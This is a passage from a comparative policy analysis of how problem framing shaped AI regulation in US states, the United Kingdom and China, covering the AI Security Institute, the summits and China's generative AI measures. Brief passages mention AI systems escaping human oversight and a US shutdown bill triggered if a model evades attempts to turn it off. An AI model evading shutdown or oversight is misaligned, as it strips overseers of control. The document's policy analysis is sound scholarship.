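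| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same | Registration, published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Neither state's law fully covers the earlier example of a model that ranks job applicants and can also help make a virus more dangerous. In Colorado, a rejected applicant will get an explanation and perhaps a human review. But the state has no rule about the model's ability to help with viruses, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can mostly avoid the law by forbidding its use in decisions like hiring. Texas could punish someone who built a system to encourage violence, but its law does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities.

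In California and New York, the developer must explain publicly how it deals with the virus. The frontier laws do nothing for the applicant, because they define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, much as the later Great American AI Act draft does. A model that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not meet that definition.

A state may address in one law what it leaves out of another. California's privacy rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Officials in both states accepted two definitions of the problem but put them in separate rules with separate enforcers. Framing seems to limit what goes into a single bill more than what a state can do overall.

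Even so, bills on catastrophic risk got further in California than bills on automated decisions. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047 but never held a final vote on AB 2930, which addressed discriminatory automated decisions. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed a bill restricting employers' use of automated decision systems. The privacy rules did not need a new vote or signature because the agency that wrote them already had the authority to do so.

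### How AI bills become partisan

Colorado's 2026 act won Republican support by shifting its focus from discrimination to transparency. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found the same pattern in earlier state laws. It draws on a survey of legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, which followed up an earlier email experiment, and on debates over AI bills in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It identifies four things that can turn an AI bill into a party dispute: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for and against the bill, and which established policy field it falls under.

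A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents said that the software did not consider race or that the concern about bias was theoretical, so the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, began to emphasise that the public could not see how it worked. The legislature removed the bias requirement, kept a rule that opened the software's documents to inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

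Interests mattered there too. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition was a leading supporter. The coalition's members earn money when defendants need bail, so software that helped courts release more people without bail threatened their business. An established industry with good lobbyists can therefore lead Republicans to support regulating a new technology that competes with it.

Illinois moved in the opposite direction. In 2019, legislators from both parties supported a bill requiring employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. Although the amendment had no enforcement provisions, a small group of Republicans voted against it.

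In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after insurers and civil rights groups opposed each other over it. A year later, a stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and it covered schools as well as the police. Jacobson and her co-authors describe this as "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach an issue to whichever policy field offers them the best chance.

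The survey gives a broader picture of where the parties differed.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in military use of autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The parties agreed on the general problem much more than on the tools, although the sample is small. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, about 43 of them Democrats, so a gap of six percentage points means little. Nobody from California or Texas responded, and the survey predates ChatGPT. The case studies cover only enacted laws, so they probably miss the worst party disputes. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that agreement on notice and consent was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats expected stronger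 rules later and Republicans hoped to avoid them.

That account fits Colorado's two laws, which came after the study's cases. It fits the frontier bills less well, because the most important opponents of SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act included the sponsors' fellow Democrats.

### Party, local industry and federal threats

Texas is the only one of the four states under Republican control, so comparing it with Colorado cannot separate the effect of framing from that of party. California and Colorado are a better comparison because both had Democratic governors and legislatures in 2024, yet California's legislature passed a bill about catastrophes and Colorado's passed one about discrimination.

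California and Colorado have different industries, though. California has the frontier developers, so they are an obvious subject for its laws. In Colorado, many of the companies that sought changes use AI rather than build it. Bankers and insurers asked for amendments in 2024, and the law treated many of them as already compliant if they followed their own sectors' rules. Local industry affected the exemptions, and perhaps also which problem legislators noticed first.

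The strength of these laws may depend more on the governor than on party or framing. Polis, Lamont, Newsom and Hochul, all Democrats, each weakened or blocked a bill from legislators in their own party. The surviving laws in Colorado, California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, whatever problem they were meant to address. The framing still determines what a company has to disclose, such as its reason for rejecting an applicant or its plan for preventing a catastrophe.

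Federal threats came too late to explain why the states chose different problems in 2024, but they could explain what happened afterwards. Since Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, the administration has been especially hostile to laws about discrimination, which it treats as ideological. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies could be deceiving their customers if they alter a model's answers to satisfy such a law. A lawyer told Stateline that this kind of pressure would push states towards narrower subjects that both parties agree on, such as deepfakes and children's safety.

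The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature had already repealed. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the commission thinks the act that replaced it raises similar concerns because developers could still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

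## How a new frame can create institutions without a law: the United Kingdom and the AI summits

While American states debated bills, the British government set up an institute to test frontier models, hosted an international summit and helped collect safety promises from the leading companies. It started this work within months of adopting the catastrophic-risk frame in 2023 and needed no new law to do it. Ministers have since promised a law to accompany these institutions, postponed it and begun to put parts of it into a bill on another subject.

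### From existing regulators to frontier risk

Before 2023, British politicians who worried about AI mostly worried about bias. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this concern to a 2016 Commons committee report. In 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". After Brexit, Boris Johnson's government adopted what it called a "pro-innovation" approach, in which existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields with a light touch. In 2022 officials asked these regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", which gave them little scope to consider catastrophes that had never happened.

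Rishi Sunak's government kept this approach in its March 2023 white paper. Ministers would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and they thought specific rules for the models behind products like ChatGPT would be premature. They also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" and spread AI through the economy.

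Two public appeals soon made the white paper look dated. In March the Future of Life Institute's pause letter called for a six-month halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4. It also asked for new regulators, certification and liability rules. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the Commons and said companies should have to show that their systems were safe. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, all three met Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

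In June Sunak announced the summit and said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He put Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge of the taskforce, which the government renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

The taskforce is the best evidence that the new frame changed what the government did as well as how ministers talked. It began as a way to build up British AI, but within a few months its main job was to test models made by others. However, £100 million was too little to build a British rival to OpenAI, so officials might have looked for a better use of the money even without the new frame.

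### A crisis without an accident

Cheung (2025) argues in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that Britain made this change of approach in response to a perceived crisis. Using policy analysis that emphasises the role of ideas, Cheung finds that policymakers had come to see AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. The paper also describes the ability to set the agenda on digital technology as a new kind of power.

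The timing supports Cheung. The same prime minister and party that had called specific rules premature in March were organising a summit on extreme risks by June, so neither an election nor a new institution can explain the change. But it could have other explanations, since by then ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, three leading AI companies had lobbied for a summit, and Sunak was looking for a global role for Britain.

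The idea of a summit also dated from 2018, when the Lords committee that dismissed superintelligence suggested that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. This resembles Kingdon's account of policymaking, in which solutions often exist before the problems they are attached to. Cheung's argument therefore explains the summit's focus on catastrophe better than it explains why a summit was held.

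No disaster had prompted the United Kingdom to act, which is unusual. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, points out that international rules have rarely come from foresight alone. Governments agreed nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and new banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper adds that framing helps determine whether people treat an incident as an isolated failure or as a wider threat. In 2023 the United Kingdom had a new framing but no incident to apply it to, which may be one reason ministers chose measures that were cheap and easy to reverse.

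### Why testing advanced and limits did not

Sunak explained his choice in a speech at the Royal Society shortly before the summit. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate. He doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that people did not yet fully understand.

In this version of the catastrophic-risk frame, the problem is that governments don't know what the models can do, and the obvious remedies are testing and research. The pause letter presented a different version, in which companies were racing to build systems that nobody could control. Anyone who accepted that version would consider testing useful but far from enough. The frame alone therefore can't explain why ministers preferred one remedy to another. Testing required no parliamentary time, and the companies were willing to cooperate. Both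 facts probably mattered as much as Sunak's diagnosis.

| Option | Position in the UK in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government testing of frontier models | The institute has done this since 2023, with the companies' consent |
| Public research on AI safety | The government funds it through the institute |
| Company safety frameworks | Sixteen companies promised them at the Seoul summit in 2024 |
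| Binding duties on frontier developers | Labour promised them in 2024 but has introduced no separate bill |
| Compulsory testing before release | The business secretary opposes it, though a clause in a cyber security bill may allow it |
| Emergency power to shut down a system | Members of the House of Lords have asked for one |
| Pause in training | Outsiders support it and some MPs have discussed it |
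| Ban on superintelligence | Outsiders support it, and a minister says existing conditions amount to one |

The first three options took effect without ever being bills, so a scale that ends with a vote and a statute doesn't fit them well. A researcher who looked only at British legislation would conclude that the new frame had achieved nothing.

Officials knew about the proposed pause, since a man who had signed the letter was running their taskforce. Critics asked why the signatories who ran AI companies didn't pause on their own if the technology was so harmful. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) attributes this question to Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry. The usual reply is that no company will stop while its rivals continue. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, but Britain could not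 impose one on companies based mostly in California.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than an existing model. The proposed prohibition had no end date and did not cover ordinary AI products.

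Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the idea to a much wider public. In the United States, it soon became the basis of Sanders's bill. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasoning that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

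John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on their material without a licence, but that is different from forbidding the developer to train it. Copyright also does little about a model that a company trains abroad and then sells in Britain. If this counts as a ban, it did not come from the catastrophic-risk frame.

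The pause still had prominent supporters in December. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic who helped found the Future of Life Institute, told the BBC on the 6th that AI training should stop for a time. On the same programme, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected even a law on testing.

### What happened to the British AI bill

The Conservatives had moved slightly towards binding rules before they lost office. In February 2024 they said that all countries would eventually want them for the most capable models, but that existing regulators could manage for now. Labour's Peter Kyle had called Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to go further. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, in July 2024.

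Officials wanted a narrow bill that would make the companies' voluntary promises binding and turn the institute into a separate public body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society. The paper argues that the institute should have a legal basis but should not become a regulator, because companies would then trust it less.

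The government did not introduce the bill. Ritchie and his co-authors think one possible reason is fear of losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said that the companies he dealt with were spending more on innovation than the whole British state, and he recommended "a bit of sense of humility". Wilkinson and colleagues similarly say that Labour turned to attracting American money and keeping its rules close to Washington's. Ministers still believed that frontier models were risky, but they had come to think that the economic cost of a law would be too high.

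In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and changed its priorities. In 2023 the institute had listed effects on society among the things it would evaluate. Kyle said it would now concentrate on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a team on criminal uses of AI. The joint paper had warned against describing the institute's role only in terms of national security, and the new name moved towards that description. However, the institute kept its interest in loss of control over AI. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks, and Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement.

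By then, the UK had begun to move towards a law by another route. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A government spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy. The protections included reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers also wanted to protect those services from AI systems that escape human oversight.

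The government tabled its amendment a week later, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent them, with the details left to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), a critic, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. An AI developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. On paper, a power over suppliers to essential services is much narrower than the law Labour promised, but it could reach many of the same companies.

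The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026). Six days later Burnham was still promising to pass it and planned another amendment. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also lists a new cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for model testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but no separate frontier AI bill.

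### When access becomes an argument against a law

Reynolds gave the fullest explanation on 6 December, when he said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly worried that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it imposed a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials feared the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

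Ministers created the institute because they took the risk seriously, but it later became a reason not to regulate. The institute can test models before release only because the companies let it, so anything that annoys them puts this access at risk. Ministers need not have intended this result. In 2023 they chose the option that was easiest to set up, and that choice later made a stricter option look less attractive.

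The fear may be exaggerated. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no AI law and still saw delays, so the AI Act can account for only part of the EU's figure. A gap of four percentage points seems a modest drawback, unless the delayed or withheld models were the most important ones. The figures are for public releases, though, and a company could release a product to British customers on time while refusing British testers early access.

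Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, something companies could do without a law. Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with Smith's description of the cyber bill, unless ministers want a power they hope never to use.

Narayan made a better case for institutions in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody enforced them, and he compared the four inspectors the government appointed in 1833 with the hundred or more technical experts at the institute. But an act of Parliament allowed the inspectors to enter mills without the owners' consent, while the institute's experts have so far had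 to ask for access.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits followed a similar path, with broad agreement that something had to be done and very little that anyone could enforce.

| Summit | Agenda | Participants | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control | 29 signatories, including the US, China and the EU | A declaration, an agreement on testing models, an international scientific report |
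| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | China did not sign the declaration, but a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the company promises | Safety commitments from 16 companies, plans for more safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, public-interest AI, work and sustainability | China signed the declaration, while the US and the UK refused | A declaration, and $400 million for a partnership called Current AI |
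| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and public benefit | First host in the developing world | A non-binding declaration |

The Seoul commitments were the most specific. Each company promised to assess its models' risks, set its own threshold for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and decide in advance what to do if it could not. California's SB 53 later required the largest developers to make a similar promise.

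The summits' name changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", and their content changed too. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls Bletchley unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but only Britain complained that it included too little about national security.

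Stone (2025), in *Paris Just Hosted a Major AI Summit*, thinks the participants limited themselves to a choice between "innovation" and "regulation" when they could have asked which AI systems people needed and whether governments should help build them. Stone considers Current AI, an attempt to build such systems with open models and shared data, the most important result of the summit. Neither the supporters of innovation nor the supporters of regulation had much reason to propose it.

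The incidents of 2026 brought catastrophic risk back into diplomacy. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026).

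Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants humans to keep control of AI, developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check their work. These are mostly the same remedies as at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the problem is now described in much more alarming terms. Wilkinson and her co-authors expected a crisis to make stronger agreements possible. The break-ins do not seem to have been a big enough crisis to do that, or perhaps governments have not had time to respond.

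### A narrow kind of governance

*Governance fix?* (Ulnicane, 2024) studied the Bletchley summit together with the G7's work on generative AI and reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It found several centres of decision-making, all dominated by a few developed countries. These countries treated governance as the management of risks and said little about what the technology was for. *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane's summary of the article, compares this approach with the "technological fix", in which engineers offer a quick solution to a social problem without involving the public. She prefers an approach that lets people help decide the purpose of AI as well as its safeguards.

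Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues similarly criticise Bletchley and the G7 process. They argue that politicians spoke of a turning point in history, but their voluntary codes and light-touch institutes were "vastly out of sync" with it. A government could answer this criticism without answering Ulnicane's, for example by introducing strict licensing by a small committee of experts, which Ulnicane would still call a governance fix.

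British spending gives Ulnicane's argument some support. By September 2024 the government had allocated £400 million to the institute until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because those regulators also have ordinary budgets. But they would handle a complaint about biased hiring software, and according to the joint paper of 2024, many of them lacked the money and expertise to do it. The spending figures don't show whether warnings of extinction caused this neglect. The evidence on that comes from experiments.

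The best reply to Ulnicane is that the summit and the taskforce left behind an institute that tests frontier models, which only the developers were doing in early 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said that the institute moved "as quickly as a tech startup", although a company is likely to praise a tester that has no power over it. The institute's work is more convincing evidence. It recently found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, and Burnham relied on its scientists when he decided how worried to be.

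This answers the criticism that the institutions were useless, but they can still be criticized as narrow. After 2025 the institute became better at answering a smaller set of questions. Public participation would not have produced the hacking result, but that result does not show whether the public wants such systems.

### The order of the British changes

Creating the institute was a second-order change. The government acquired a new instrument and a new kind of expertise, but Sunak said throughout that innovation came first. The 2025 renaming adjusted the same instrument, so it was at most a first-order change, though it mattered a lot to people who had hoped the institute would study bias. If the cyber bill passes with powers over AI developers, that will be another second-order change and a clear example of layering.

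Burnham's speech in November sounded like a change of goals. Reynolds's interview a week later is better evidence of the government's priorities, because he was discussing a conflict between goals and put access to the newest models ahead of compulsory testing. His answer doesn't prove that growth still comes first, because access is partly a safety goal. British testers and cyber defenders need the models. Since the institute can only advise, ministers have been able to avoid choosing between a company's product and their own scientists' warnings, a choice that a licensing system would force them to make openly.

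## How the responsible agency sets the options: China

Like Britain, China has no general AI law, but it has had binding rules on AI services since the early 2020s. Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, an agency that the Communist Party built up to control information online. The agency regulates chatbots much as it earlier regulated social media platforms. Other parts of the Chinese state have different goals for AI, and the government has considered more options as they have become involved.

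### Growth and social order

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The council expected AI to increase growth, improve public services and strengthen national security. According to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025), the plan also called for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025.

Officials also use a stability frame, in which AI threatens social order by spreading false or politically unwelcome information. Mark and Morison connect this frame to Xi Jinping's doctrine of "holistic" national security, which covers political, cultural and social stability. In their view, officials who see AI this way are more concerned about the state losing control than about the erosion of individual freedom. Risse, at Harvard, similarly argues that China's digital laws put national security and social stability first,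 which in practice means Party control.

The two frames coexist partly because officials apply them to different users of AI. The Supreme People's Court told courts to develop capable AI systems by 2025, and the government promotes AI across public services, but the rules on risk apply mostly to private platforms. China's 2021 privacy law gives people the right to refuse some automated decisions and to have them explained, but it has broad exemptions for state agencies. A job applicant therefore has some protection against a company's hiring software, while police surveillance receives little official scrutiny.

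### Each agency's tools

| Rule or document | Lead body | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021 | Cyberspace Administration | Registration of algorithms, opt-outs for users, promotion of "positive energy" |
| Rules on "deep synthesis", such as deepfakes, 2022 | Cyberspace Administration | Labels, duties on platforms |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration, with six other bodies | Security assessments, registration, responsibility for content |
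| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | A national standards committee | Non-binding guidance on risks |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Visible and machine-readable labels |
| Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | National legislature | Support for research, risk monitoring |
| Opinion on AI cases, 2026 | Supreme People's Court | Liability |

An internet regulator has reason to prefer the instruments in the first three rows. It can't check every sentence users read, so it makes platforms responsible for the content, asks them to register and requires them to remove whatever is forbidden. The same approach works for a chatbot if the main worry is what the public will read.

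The agency's first draft of the generative AI measures reused these tools directly. For security assessments, it referred companies to existing rules on online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It took registration from the rules on algorithms, labels from the rules on deep synthesis and real-name accounts from the Cybersecurity Law. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, describes this reuse as a strength. In an interview published in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (李, 2026), Dai says that experience with social media, online games and e-commerce has produced a complete set of reusable tools.

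The European Commission relied on product law for similar reasons. In China, though, the habits of the Cyberspace Administration are harder to separate from the frame, because the Party already saw online information as a threat to order when it gave the agency its powers. The Supreme People's Court offers a partial test of whether the agency's habits matter separately. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that under the court's opinion, the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The standard of care rises with the system's autonomy and is stricter still for robots. The court used liability because that is what courts deal with, whereas the Cyberspace Administration had done little with it.

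### How the generative AI measures changed in 2023

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Cyberspace Administration consulted on its draft from 11 April to 10 May 2023. It adopted the final version on 10 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

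| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Security assessment and registration | All providers, before launch | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
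| Excessive reliance or addiction | Prevent it among all users | Prevent it among children |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No separate ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No amounts |

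The change to the accuracy rule matters most for developers. Language models produce false statements unpredictably, so no company could have promised that its output would always be true, but a company can meet a duty to take effective measures.

Other changes matter less than they seem to. The Chinese wording of the draft's scope could already be read as covering only services for the public. If so, the exemption mostly clarified the scope. A popular chatbot can surely influence public opinion, so the narrower assessment duty still applies to the services officials care about most. The deleted fines were at most about $14,000, and penalties in other laws remain. The final version also dropped the article requiring real names, but the Cybersecurity Law still requires them.

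The final version contains much more about development. It puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. New passages encourage Chinese-made chips, shared computing power and public platforms for training data. The draft had only one article of this kind.

But the final version also contains more security language. It adds protecting national security to the measures' stated purposes and forbids content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft had not required, and regulators can act against foreign services that break the rules. Zou and Zhang describe the measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content, which remains a fair description of the final text.

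The Cyberspace Administration issued the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final version, including the ministries for science and for industry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner. Those three are responsible for the growth that the 2017 plan promised. The only evidence that they added the new passages is that the passages first appeared in the version they helped issue. Mark and Morison cite research that attributes the lighter text to objections from industry, which the ministries may have passed on.

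The basic instruments stayed in place whichever agency was responsible. The negotiations changed how strict the duties were and whom they covered, so most of the changes were first-order. Neither version requires tests for dangerous capabilities before a company trains a model. The measures would not cover a developer that built a model that helps design a more dangerous virus but kept it inside the laboratory. This exclusion makes sense if the danger begins when the public can use a service, but much less sense if the danger is that people lose control of a powerful system.

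Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In June 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office announced what Geopolitechs calls the first publicly disclosed penalties under the measures. Some websites had skipped security assessments, and three had resumed services that officials had ordered offline. The violations included a cloned voice, instructions for exposing people's private information, and pornography.

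### The comprehensive law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most Chinese laws. The 2025 plan replaced the draft law with a promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, denied that this was a retreat and pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law had also dropped out of annual plans before it passed.

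Others kept asking for a general AI law. In 2023 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that would have required permits for AI on a government "negative list". In 2025 Quan Heng and other deputies to the National People's Congress proposed sorting AI into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk uses, much as the EU does. They also wanted more research funding, social impact assessments and clearer rules on liability.

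The government's promises of AI legislation grew stronger during 2026. In March the legislature's leaders promised only to "strengthen research" on it, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). In May the State Council's plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation, a word the 2025 promise did not use. The NDRC repeated the commitment in July, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports, and again in November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no national AI law then. On 6 November the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures the committee passed that day.

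The NDRC's prominence suggests that the law may focus more on development than the Cyberspace Administration's rules do. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants it to put innovation first, with regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and tolerance for mistakes. But Zhi would also move algorithm registration and security assessments from agency rules into higher-ranking law. The Cyberspace Administration's tools could therefore remain in use even if it no longer leads. It isn't clear that it has lost the lead, since the agency that announces a law may not be the one drafting it.

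### Frontier risk in standards and plans

Catastrophic risk has entered Chinese policy mainly through documents that are not laws. The standards committee's 2024 framework stressed fairness, transparency and socialist values, and the second version added a principle on preventing loss of control in September 2025. The following month, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) reports that the new article on AI supports research and strengthens monitoring of security risks. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026.

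In November the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI. If these cover development, they could apply to models that the 2023 measures exempt. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, connects the plan to fears that AI could escape human control, but Wang does not mention this in the remarks Caixin reports. The government has published no text or timetable, so nobody outside it can tell whether the standards will require tests for dangerous capabilities or mostly extend existing checks to an earlier stage.

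These steps look like layering, since all the content rules remain in place.

### Did all three governments soften?

Mark and Morison compare three definitions of the problem. They trace the American "innovation gap" to a long preference for letting companies lead, which they find in the Clinton administration's 1997 principles for electronic commerce. They connect the EU's "trust deficit" to its precautionary principle, which favours strict rules where the science is uncertain. China's definition of the problem as a "stability risk" explains why its regulators check content in advance and offer individuals less redress afterwards.

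To test their claim that all three governments softened their rules after 2024, the table sets some of their evidence beside later events.

| Government | Evidence of softening | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Repeal of Biden's order, and new guidance that agencies must remove barriers to innovation | Export controls that forced a model off the market, and bills to let the government block releases |
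| European Union | Withdrawal of the liability directive | Delayed duties for high-risk AI, but new enforcement powers over general-purpose models and a ban on nudifier apps |
| China | The lighter final version of the 2023 measures | An AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, a court opinion on liability and faster work on a general law |

The claim was reasonable for Washington and Brussels in 2025. In May of that year, Csernatoni (2025) also saw a deregulatory shift in the EU and warned that it could erode democratic oversight. The evidence for China was already weaker, because the main example dates from 2023 and can't show a trend that began after 2024. China was also about to raise penalties. China Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes higher fines and the possible loss of licences for serious offences.

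The claim that innovation takes priority over precaution no longer holds for the most capable models in the United States or the EU. 刘 and 李 (2026), in *2026全球AI立法大变局*, told Chinese readers that the shutdown bill introduced in Congress in July could apply after ten deaths, or if a model evaded attempts to turn it off.

However, Mark and Morison were writing about automated decisions, especially those of public bodies, and their claim has held up better there. The EU has postponed its duties for hiring software, and Colorado has dropped its duty to prevent discrimination. Governments became stricter about what a model might do on its own or if people misused it, while they relaxed or delayed rules on how employers and officials use AI. Giving each government a single problem definition hides this split. It also hides differences between agencies, since "stability risk" describes the Cyberspace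 Administration much better than the NDRC.

### What closed drafting hides

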